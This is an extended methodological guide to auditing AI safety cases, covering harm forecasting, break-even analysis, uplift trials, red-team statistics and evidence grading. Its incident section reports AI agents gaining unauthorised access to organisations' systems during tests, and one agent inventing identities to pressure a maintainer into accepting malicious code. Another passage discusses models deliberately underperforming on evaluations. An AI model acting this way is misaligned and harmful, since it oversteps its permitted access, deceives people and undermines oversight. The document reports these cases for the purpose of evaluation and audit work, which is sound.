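The developer should state a threshold precisely enough that independent reviewers would agree on whether a model had crossed it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a disputed threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which concerns AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic reaches it when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In its stock market filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on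 its report, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's range for the speedup, 1.3 to 3, is compatible with either view, so nobody could have scored a forecast of the crossing date. The developer should specify the test and its version, the success rate, the rule for cheating, who does the measuring, and what happens if the uncertainty range includes the threshold.

The forecast should give probabilities for several dates and a probability that the capability won't arrive within the period. It should allow for measurement errors, a change in the growth rate, and a mismatch between the test and the real task. The developer should also date the forecast and list the findings that would make it issue a new one. Annual updates may be too slow, because at the fastest rate in METR's table, a time horizon would grow about 17-fold in the 12 months between reviews under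 the EU Code.

The developer should then back-test its method by applying it to data from an earlier date and comparing the forecast with what happened next. METR's figures allow a small back-test. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 3.5 hours on the January 2026 task set. Extending that by six months at METR's three doubling times gives predictions of about 7, 9 and 15 hours for February 2026. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, between the predictions of the two faster trends. The test is fair in that METR published the doubling times before it measured Opus 4.6. But it is a single comparison over six months, and the measurements were corrected partway through, so it gives little support to a forecast for 2028. A proper back-test would repeat this from many starting dates and report how often the result fell inside the predicted range.

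The early end of the distribution should set the safety margin. Suppose an unprotected model above the threshold would add 1 in 500 to the yearly risk of a major attack, and the limit on that risk is 1 in 10,000. Even if nothing else added risk, the chance of spending the year with such a model unprotected would have to stay below 5%. Suppose also that the developer sees a 5% chance of crossing the threshold by September 2027 and a 50% chance by June 2028, and that the safeguards take six months to build. If the developer planned around the median, it would start work in December 2027, when the model may already have crossed the threshold. To keep the chance of being late to about 5%, it has to start by March 2027.

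## Checking the calculation behind a harm forecast

Developers usually quantify the harm a model could cause by multiplying several estimates. The result can be badly wrong even when every estimate looks reasonable, because small errors compound and events that the calculation treats as independent may share a cause. A practitioner can find many of these problems with a spreadsheet.

### SaferAI's six steps

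SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published one of the more detailed methods for this in December 2025. It's the method whose grid of 560 attack combinations came up earlier. Murray and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those factors for a world without AI, which gives the baseline.
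4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark results.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as the indicator rises.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for total harm.

For deliberate attacks, the method uses four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success.

AI could increase the number of people who attempt attacks, the number of attempts each person makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, or the damage attackers do once they get in. Forecasts usually split the probability of success further into probabilities for the steps of an attack, all of which have to succeed.

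The fifth step is supported by the least data, because nobody has measured how a benchmark score translates into real attacks. Experts instead estimate what the value of a factor would be if a given test task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve.

### The nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measured harm in dollars a year and compared three situations: attackers without useful AI, with the best AI of about October 2025, and with AI that can solve the hardest tasks in two hacking benchmarks.

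In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time increased the expected harm. Expected harm was higher still with the strongest AI. No single factor drove the increase across all the models, and the number of attempts per actor was not the largest driver in any of them.

In the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, expected harm fell when attackers got AI. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the simulated experts who gave the estimates (language models playing the part of specialists) predicted that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Second, their ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which alone can lower an average.

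For quantities such as damage, the method fits a distribution with the average

(lower limit + 4 × best guess + upper limit) / 6.

Suppose the baseline has a best guess of $300,000 in damage per attack, with limits of $100,000 and $2 million. The average is $550,000. If an expert changes only the upper limit for attackers with AI, lowering it to $600,000, the average drops to about $317,000. AI then appears to cut the damage by 42%, even though the best guess is the same. When a calculation shows AI reducing harm, the practitioner should compare the two ranges before accepting an explanation about how attackers behave.

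Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They consider the results illustrative and more useful for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. A developer that quotes one of the dollar figures to justify a release goes against this advice. The "current" AI in these models is also more than a year old.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer claims that AI will add less than $50 million a year to the damage from one kind of cyberattack. All the figures in this example are invented.

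| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Claim fails at |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups that attack** | 200 | 260 | 303 |
| **Attempts per group per year** | 10 | 14 | 16.3 |
| **Probability of success** | 2% | 3% | 3.5% |
| **Damage per success** | $500,000 | $550,000 | $641,000 |

The expected yearly harm is

200 × 10 × 2% × $500,000 = $20 million without AI, and

260 × 14 × 3% × $550,000 = about $60 million with it.

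The uplift is about $40 million, so the claim seems to hold with $10 million to spare. No factor rose by more than half, but together the increases tripled the harm.

The last column gives the break-even values. The claim fails once harm with AI reaches $70 million, which is the baseline plus the limit. If the other factors stay the same, this happens at a success probability of

$70 million / (260 × 14 × $550,000) ≈ 3.5%.

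This figure is more useful to an auditor than the central estimate of $40 million. Nobody can observe the $40 million directly, even after the year is over, because that would require knowing the harm in the same year without AI. But the auditor can ask what evidence shows that attackers succeed less than 3.5% of the time. If the true rate is 3%, showing with 95% confidence that it is below 3.5% takes more than 3,000 recorded attempts, nearly as many as the 3,640 forecast for the whole year. A developer that got its 3% from 50 trials can't rule out 3.5%, so it hasn't supported its claim.

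With a limit of $600 million, the success probability could reach 31% before the claim failed, so fairly rough evidence might be enough. The central estimate is $40 million in both cases, but the developer needs very different evidence.

Break-even values for single factors can still make a claim look more robust than it is. In the example, a single factor would have to be about 17% higher than estimated to break the claim on its own, but if all four factors are higher at once, 4% each is enough.

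The auditor also needs to check the baseline and find out whether the developer used it to estimate the success rate with AI, because that determines whether an error in the baseline raises or lowers the uplift. Suppose the true success rate without AI is 2.5%, which makes the baseline $25 million. If the developer estimated the 3% success rate with AI independently, the uplift falls to $35 million. But if the developer got the 3% by assuming that AI makes success one and a half times as likely, the rate with AI becomes 3.75%, the uplift rises to just over $50 million, and the claim fails.

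SaferAI's baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, whereas a safety case usually concerns what one new model adds. Suppose that AI systems already on the market have raised the yearly harm from $20 million to $45 million, and the new model raises it to $60 million. The new model then accounts for $15 million of the $40 million that AI adds in total. A developer can fairly use the smaller figure if its claim is about its own model. But if every developer did so, each could stay under its limit while the total kept growing, so the board should see both figures.

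### When steps succeed together

Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that success at the first step raises the chance at each later step to 50%, perhaps because whatever got the attacker through it also helps with the others. The chance becomes

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%,

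which is 125 times as high.

All four 10% figures can still be correct. If attackers who would fail the first step would succeed at each later one about 5.6% of the time, the overall rate at each later step is still 10%. An auditor who checks each step separately would find no error. Without knowing how the steps depend on each other, an auditor can conclude from the four rates only that the chance of completing the attack is between zero and 10%.

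Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. Multiplying these probabilities is valid if the experts answered that question, which the auditor should check by reading their written reasons. An expert who relied on a statistic about all attackers, rather than only those who completed the earlier steps, has probably given too low a figure.

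The method does less to account for dependence between the four main factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people may attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed, but they don't model this link. In the invented example, a success rate of 3.3% and 290 groups would bring the uplift to about $54 million. That would make the claim false, even though neither figure reaches its own break-even value.

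Faulty capability tests can also affect many estimates at once. If testers don't try hard enough, or the AI system deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on the results will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if the calculation included it.

### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies made a similar mistake about dependence. Banks turned mortgages into securities with several layers, and the bottom layers took the first losses. The lower layers were hard to sell, so banks pooled those from many securities into new products called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Although these layers were often rated BBB, the agencies rated most of the resulting CDO notes AAA, their highest grade. According to FCIC's *The CDO Machine*, part of the official US inquiry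 into the crisis, the agencies believed that if one security went bad, a second was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the estimated risk depends on assuming that defaults are independent. Take ten securities that each have a 5% chance of default, and a top layer that loses money only if at least five of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 16,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a national housing slump in which each security has a 50% chance of default, and that defaults are rarer otherwise, so the overall rate stays at 5%. The top layer's chance of losing money is then about 1 in 32.

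When house prices fell, the securities turned out to be highly correlated. The FCIC found that the models had assumed good loans in one region would offset losses in another, but borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country.

The agencies' past record gave little warning. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate report, cites Standard & Poor's figures up to mid-September 2007 that put the cumulative default rate at 0.04% for mortgage securities first rated AAA and 1.09% for those first rated BBB. Anyone forecasting from that record would have expected 4 in every 10,000 AAA securities to default. Yet the agencies had already begun mass downgrades that July, and they eventually cut the vast majority of those AAA ratings to junk, according to the same report. A downgrade isn't a default, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But investors in CDOs also lost about two-thirds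 of the $641 billion issued, by one later estimate.

Besides relying on wrong assumptions about correlation, CDO ratings included adjustments that were hard to explain. Griffin and Tang found these by comparing the ratings with the output of a rating agency's own model. CDOs for which the model supported a smaller AAA share tended to get larger adjustments, and those with larger adjustments later performed worse. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA notes met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. If the agency had followed its model and its standards, the notes would have averaged BBB. An auditor who checked only the model would have missed this, because the published ratings differed from the model's output.

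The conflict of interest in issuer-paid ratings helps explain why nobody corrected them. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank could take a product to a more compliant agency. The practitioner can at least make such pressure on a harm forecast easier to spot by recording every manual change between the calculation and the published figure.

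### Carrying the uncertainty through

In the invented example, the developer multiplied four single values. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the developer would instead give each factor a range. A computer would then draw a random value from each range, multiply the values, record the product, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the products shows how uncertain the result is, given the uncertainty in the factors.

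Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from one expert's answers. An expert who thinks AI helps attackers a lot has probably given high values throughout. Mixing that expert's values with other experts' would let high and low estimates cancel out, making the final range too narrow.

Suppose the developer is 90% sure that each of the four with-AI factors lies between half and twice its estimate. Suppose also that the factors vary independently and follow log-normal distributions, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative and are sometimes very large. Half the runs then give a total above $60 million, and 5% give more than $240 million. If the baseline stays at $20 million, the uplift has a 43% chance of exceeding the limit.

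The average total is about $86 million, well above the middle value of $60 million, because the high runs are further from the middle than the low runs are. The expected uplift is therefore $66 million, so a claim that the *expected* uplift is below $50 million is false, even though none of the developer's estimates has changed. In the one cyber model that human experts estimated, the average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. The practitioner should check that "expected harm" in a safety case means the average of a distribution, not best guesses multiplied together.

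Dependence between the factors also affects the result. If all four are high together or low together, the top 5% of runs start at $960 million instead of $240 million.

### How an average can hide the tail

Suppose that one successful attack in 1,000 costs $100 million and the rest cost $450,000 each. The average is still about $550,000, so the expected yearly harm with AI is still about $60 million. But nine years out of ten would cost about $49 million, and the tenth would cost about $150 million or more. A board that saw only the average would not know that such a year was possible.

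The data may not reveal it either. A file of 100 past attacks has a 90% chance of containing none of the expensive kind. An analyst who averaged such a file would report $450,000 with no sign that anything was missing.

SaferAI's simulation doesn't solve this problem, because its ranges describe how unsure the experts are about averages. Each run calculates the expected harm for one set of averages and leaves out how much harm varies by chance from year to year. In the example just given, every run could return $60 million even if one year in ten cost $150 million. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates the risk when rare attacks cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling these attacks separately. They also mention a possible extension, a two-level simulation whose inner loop would simulate this chance variation.

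Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by Paté-Cornell that runs from level 0, naming the hazard, to level 5. A single best estimate, such as $40 million, is at level 3. At level 4, the analyst draws a curve showing the probability that harm reaches at least each amount, and at level 5, several such curves to show how far the experts or data sources disagree. Touzet and colleagues recommend the higher levels for high-stakes decisions about AI. A board deciding whether to accept a small chance of a catastrophe needs at least level 4, because a best estimate doesn't show that chance.

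### What the simulated range leaves out

Touzet and colleagues distinguish estimation error, caused by too little data, from approximation error, caused by differences between the calculation and the world. More data usually reduces estimation error but not approximation error. The range of results from a simulation reflects only the uncertainty that someone has put into the simulation.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may have routes outside the model, but leave them out for simplicity. In the invented example, omitted routes causing $10 million of harm a year, a sixth of the harm in the calculation, would invalidate the claim.

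Other simplifications make the estimates too high. The nine cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities and that defenders don't respond to AI by improving their defences. Nobody has measured the net effect of the errors in both directions, so a developer can't assume that such a model is conservative.

Murray and colleagues suggest that a developer that relies on safeguards might add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets around them. Suppose the chance is 10%. That could mean that about 26 of the 260 groups get through each year, or that there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes a method that works for all 260. The average is the same, but the second is far more dangerous in a bad year. The developer should explain which one it means.

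The best way to gauge the structural error is for a second team to build its own calculation without seeing the first. If the first team estimates $40 million, with a range of $30 million to $50 million, and the second estimates $120 million, the gap shows that the first team's range was too narrow. As with scenario lists, agreement between the teams is less informative.

### Tests in order

The practitioner should start with the errors that would make later tests pointless and leave the most laborious work until last.

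1. Rebuild the total from the developer's table of inputs, without using its code. If the result differs from the reported figure, find out why before going on.
2. Ask for every change that anyone made to the result after the calculation, with its size and the reason.
3. Check that the units match. An attacker may run a campaign against thousands of targets at once. If "attempt" means a campaign against 100 targets in one factor and an attack on one target in another, the total will be wrong by a factor of 100.
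4. Check that the limit and the calculation cover the same harm. If the $50 million limit is for all cyberattacks and the calculation is for one kind, being under the limit means little.
5. Find the break-even value of each factor, then the percentage by which all of them would have to rise together.
6. Move each factor to the low and high ends of its range while holding the others still. Look for more evidence on the factors that change the result most. There may be no clear winner: in the nine cyber models, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.
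7. Move factors that share a cause together, such as the success rate and the number of attackers.
8. Change the upper limits and shapes of the distributions. Suppose that the $550,000 for damage comes from a best guess of $300,000 and limits of $100,000 and $2 million, as in the earlier illustration. Raising the upper limit to just over $2.5 million then breaks the claim, and experts often have little basis for choosing between two such limits.
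9. Repeat the simulation with new random draws. In a simulation of 1,000 runs, the top 5% is only 50 results, so the figure for a bad outcome may shift noticeably.
10. Simulate individual years, including rare and expensive attacks, and report the chance that harm exceeds several stated amounts.
11. Change the structure by adding an omitted route, removing a safeguard or letting defenders respond.
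12. Plant some errors in a copy of the inputs and see whether the developer's expert reviewer finds them.

Murray and colleagues tried the last test on one of their reviewers. They falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they had warned him that some values might be false, and his only comment on two of the three was that they seemed a little high. A reviewer who isn't expecting errors might let such figures pass.

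### Whether the numbers do more harm than good

Critics object that giving a figure like $40 million implies knowledge that nobody has. Some people who favour numerical estimates share this concern. Touzet and colleagues warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers more weight than their accuracy deserves, especially when they look precise. For new or rare events, Wisakanto and colleagues prefer coarse bands that span orders of magnitude.

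Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two experts may both write that AI "significantly" increases the risk when one means by a fifth and the other tenfold. If one instead writes 260 groups and the other 900, they know what to argue about. Numbers are also easier to prove wrong. If a calculation predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses hardly change, that is strong evidence against it.

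This check is difficult because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, AI capabilities and patterns of attack are both changing fast, which makes it hard to attribute a rise or fall in damage to AI. They suggest using their calculations to predict the results of uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI, and registering the predictions beforehand. Numerical estimates make it easier to see where people disagree, and until forecasters have a record of such predictions, that is a much stronger argument for using them than the claim that experience will correct them.

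The reply is convincing for the separate factors, where experts can compare figures and reasons. It is much less convincing for the total, which is what a board is most likely to remember. Developers should therefore publish the factors, their ranges and the break-even values, and round the total to the precision the evidence supports. In the invented example, the uplift might be given as $10 million to $100 million. The $50 million limit falls inside that range, so the evidence would be too weak for the developer to claim that the uplift is below the limit.

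## Judging the evidence under each estimate

In the invented cyberattack calculation, the claim failed if attackers succeeded 3.5% of the time instead of 3%. A practitioner still has to find out where the 3% came from, because the same number can come from an experiment, a database or a colleague's hunch.

US regulators dealt with this problem at WIPP, the nuclear waste site in New Mexico. Under 40 CFR 194.26, an applicant may use expert judgement, but not in place of "information that could reasonably be obtained through data collection or experimentation". The rule binds only WIPP, but the practitioner can ask of any estimate in an AI safety case whether somebody could have measured the quantity instead.

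### What the WIPP rule requires

The Department of Energy applied in October 1996 and reported no formal use of experts. EPA's *CARD No. 26 Expert Judgment* (1998) reports that the agency then found 149 model inputs that the department attributed to "professional judgment", without adequate records of their origin. The rule has no category for professional judgment. The department's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014* (2014) explains that an input must come from data, an experiment or a formal elicitation, in which experts answer set questions under a documented procedure.

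The department improved its records, and the agency accepted 148 of the inputs without asking for new experiments. The exception was the size of the waste particles, which affects how much radioactive material would escape if somebody drilled into the site by accident. Neither existing data nor a feasible experiment could determine the size, so the agency made the department ask a panel of six experts.

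An applicant that relies on expert judgement has to document a good deal. Under the rule and the agency's guidance, the file should contain:

- every place in the application that relies on the judgement;
- the reason nobody obtained data, and the time and effort an experiment would have taken;
- the experts' names and employers, the questions, the background material and a record of the discussions;
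- every expert's opinion, including those the applicant didn't use;
- evidence that the experts knew enough to answer, and that the applicant used the answer for the purpose it had told them about.

The panel normally needs at least five members, two-thirds of them from outside the department and its contractors. Nobody who will use the panel's answer may be a member, and the public must have a chance to present its views.

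Having outsiders review a finished number doesn't meet these requirements. The department once asked the agency to assume that warning markers and similar measures would prevent accidental drilling for 700 years. The department had written the proposal itself and shown it to three peer reviewers. The agency refused, partly because this was not an expert elicitation. An AI developer that writes "external experts reviewed our estimate" may also have only shown experts a finished number.

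### Could somebody have measured it?

For an AI forecast, the most useful item in the file is the estimate of time and effort. A developer can easily claim that an experiment would be impractical, but an auditor can now compare that claim with what a real trial required. A large laboratory trial, discussed below, cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author's post for METR (2026), and took a team of four more than a year.

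Under the WIPP rule, lack of time can justify using judgement. AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. But a developer chooses its own release date, so it is partly responsible for the shortage of time. The practitioner should ask whether the developer could have run the experiment earlier on a previous model.

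The post proposes trials about twice a year, separate from any release, to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This makes sense if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. It doesn't work for a model that the company can't recall, for example because anyone can download it.

In the cyberattack example, the developer could measure the success rate by having people attack a copy of a company network with and without the model. Insurers' records could supply much of the evidence for the damage per attack. The developer could count known criminal groups, but not groups that will form because the model exists, so part of the figure of 260 has to be a judgement. If the safety case cites "expert judgement" for all four factors, the practitioner should send back at least the estimates of success rate and damage per attack.

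### Capability benchmarks

Measured numbers need scrutiny too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument in a safety case as the reasoning that connects a piece of evidence to a claim. Developers often leave this reasoning unstated, so the practitioner has to write it out before judging whether it holds.

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. As with precursor capabilities, a low score is evidence of safety only if the dangerous task requires the skills tested. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators who understand the threat as well as the attackers do may be able to justify this assumption for human misuse. They see no way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which may find ways to cause harm that no human would use. A high score is evidence of danger only if an attacker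 could turn those skills into a successful attack, which also depends on equipment, money and practical skill.

In biology, developers can no longer get much reassurance from low benchmark scores. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the METR post. Its author concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk.

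Touzet and colleagues make a more general point: a capability score is an input to a risk calculation and can't replace its output.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. A developer relying on low scores should at least report how it checked for deliberate underperformance.

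### Human uplift trials

A human uplift trial assigns people at random to work with or without AI, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI, which they can't do with any benchmark. To apply the result to real attacks, the developer has to assume that attackers resemble the participants, that the tasks resemble an attack, and that the tested model resembles the one the claim is about. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task and system.

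A common fault in uplift studies is that some people in the comparison group use AI, which makes AI look safer than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that they may use it after hours or meet it inside a search engine. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, and 30% of the comparison group use it. That group then succeeds 13% of the time, and the measured uplift falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.5.

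Small trials are another problem. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies, including a laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift and a pilot with five people in each group. With groups of five, four successes against one would still give a one-sided p-value of about 0.10, which researchers don't usually count as significant. A developer therefore learns almost nothing from a finding of "no significant uplift" in such a study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should also use qualitative observations of how people work with the AI. These observations would help explain a result, but they can't supply a missing probability.

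The measured benefit of AI can depend heavily on the choice of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on on-screen biology problems as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A trial in a real laboratory found no comparable improvement.

### The trial by Hong and colleagues

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus. The researchers registered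 the main outcome in advance, and assessors didn't know which group each result came from.

The main outcome was whether someone completed three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completed all three core tasks** | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| **Core tasks, statistical model** | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
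| **A typical task, statistical model** | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The lower rows come from a model that pools results across all five tasks, because so few people completed the core sequence. The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps with a typical task. Participants with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

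A developer can't use this trial to claim that AI gave no uplift. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected.

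The trial also doesn't support a claim of large uplift. The group with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome, and the pooled estimate of 1.4 is modest and its interval includes no effect. The interval's upper limit of 2.62 is fairly good evidence against a fivefold effect on a typical task for people like the participants. But Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered.

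Whether the trial helps a developer depends on the break-even value. If a safety case would still hold at a fourfold uplift, the trial gives it useful support, at least for the models tested. If the case fails at a 1.5-fold uplift, the trial can't show whether it holds, because 1.5 is close to the middle of the range.

The participants were mostly undergraduates, so the result is weak evidence about experts. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to obtain for themselves. The participants may also have used AI badly, since 40% of those who had it never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An attacker with months to practise might do better, but it isn't clear that practice alone would help, because participants who used AI more weren't detectably more successful at the task where the researchers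 checked this.

### What a mid-2025 result implies for later models

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through the study. METR's time horizon for the leading models more than tripled in the six months after GPT-5's release. That measure covers mostly computer work, so it doesn't measure how much more useful newer models are in a laboratory, but the increase makes "no change" a poor assumption. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

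For a forecast about a 2027 model, the most useful figure is probably the success rate without AI. It was 6.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 15%, and experts had disagreed widely about it. The trial measured uplift at only one point in time, so it doesn't show a trend. To extrapolate, a developer needs to run the same trial with a later model. According to the METR post, adding a model is straightforward once a team has recruited the participants.

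The trial also shows why the WIPP rule puts measurement first. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result. The median predictions were a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it, an uplift of 2.25. A developer who used these predictions instead of running the trial would have overestimated the success rate with AI about fivefold.

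Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The forecasters' median estimate of that risk only roughly doubled when they were asked to imagine a later trial with a fivefold uplift. So even with a precise trial, estimating how much laboratory skill leads to harm would still depend heavily on judgement.

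### Red-team exercises

Red-teamers who get a model to do something dangerous have shown that it can, at least under their conditions. If they fail, the developer has to infer that attackers would fail too, and that inference depends on how the red-teamers' effort compares with the attackers'.

If each person has a 0.3% chance of finding a particular way past the safeguards, a team of 20 testers has about a 6% chance of finding it, while 1,000 attackers have about a 95% chance. The developer could therefore truthfully report that its testers found nothing, only days before an attacker finds a way past the safeguards.

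Giving testers more access can partly make up for having fewer of them than there are public users. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers models without safety training and letting them train the models further, while the public gets only monitored access. If testers with those advantages still can't produce the dangerous result, their failure is much better evidence that the public can't either.

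Lack of time is often the biggest weakness. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. As with precursor tests, a report that doesn't record who looked, what access they had and how long they spent supports only the claim that some people tried and failed.

### Incident records

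Several AI agents attacked real organisations during tests in 2026. On 28 July, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

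On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs across the three incidents.

Even a few incidents can show that an earlier estimate was wrong. Suppose a safety case from early 2026 had put the chance of such a break-in at 1 in 1 million per run. Over 141,006 runs, that implies an average of 0.141 incidents. If incidents are independent, the chance of three or more is

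1 − e^(−0.141) × (1 + 0.141 + 0.141²/2) ≈ 0.0004,

or about 1 in 2,400. The developer would have to raise its estimate. Anthropic may have missed some incidents, but finding more would only make the old figure look worse.

Turning the incidents into a new rate is much harder. The institute found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about 0.004%, nearly 2,000 times less often. These rates don't show how dangerous one organisation's agents were compared with the other's, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the filters against misuse, and counted a wider range of actions. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

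Even within the institute's exercise, the counts are hard to interpret. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, against one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't independent. The institute says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

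To estimate a rate, the practitioner also needs to know how many incidents went unnoticed. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusion (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*), so anyone relying on victims' reports would have counted one incident instead of three. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, although its own earliest incident dated from April.

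Public databases add delays and counting problems. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor dated 1 September, covers all three break-ins, so someone counting entries could record them as one event, months after the first break-in.

A developer can estimate how many incidents its searches miss by planting fake ones in its records. If reviewers find 15 of 20 fakes, the search catches about 75% of incidents, so finding six runs with real incidents suggests there are about eight in all. The fakes have to be as hard to spot as real incidents, or the developer will underestimate how many it misses.

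### Analogies and theoretical arguments

When there is little direct evidence, developers may draw analogies to other technologies, such as forecasting the spread of AI-assisted hacking from that of earlier hacking tools. The analogy is useful only if both cases share the same driver of risk. If earlier tools spread slowly because they were hard to use, they are a poor guide to how fast an AI assistant that gives users instructions will spread. An analogy can suggest a mechanism to look for or a rough starting range, but the developer still needs evidence that the mechanism applies.

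Developers can also choose a reassuring analogy after deciding on the answer. The practitioner can ask for the closest case that supports the opposite conclusion, and why the developer rejected it. Comparisons with current practice need similar care because, as Lee and colleagues note, developers often compare an AI system with a human or automated system that nobody formally certified. Saying that an AI system is no worse than current practice is a weak safety claim if nobody knows how safe current practice is.

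A theoretical argument derives a conclusion from assumptions, and its usual weakness is that the real system doesn't satisfy them. For example, a mathematical proof can show that guessing a long random key is infeasible, but not that an employee will keep the key secret. Theory is also often better at showing that something could happen than at estimating how often. According to AISI, the kind of goal-directed deception in its exercise had been largely theoretical until recently. People who warned about it were right that it could happen, but practitioners couldn't have used their arguments to estimate its probability per run.

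### Grading the evidence

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who study the use of science in policy, proposed in 1990 that a number should come with a record of its quality. Their pedigree matrix grades how people produced the number, separately from its stated uncertainty. The original uses a scale from 0 to 4 to grade research on criteria such as theory, data and peer acceptance. The version below uses a scale from 0 to 3 and four questions better suited to AI forecasts. The IAASB's evidence list includes some of the same topics but has no grades.

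| Grade | Directness | Age | Independence from the developer | Could the result have gone against the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | Measures the quantity itself in the setting of the claim | Covers the present model and safeguards | Outsiders designed, funded and ran the work | Yes, and the test would rarely have missed a problem |
| **2** | Measures the same quantity in a simpler or different setting | Covers the previous generation of models | Outsiders ran it with some industry money or influence | Yes, but the test could easily have missed a problem |
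| **1** | Measures something related | Covers older models | The developer ran it and outsiders checked the data | Only if the developer chose to read it that way |
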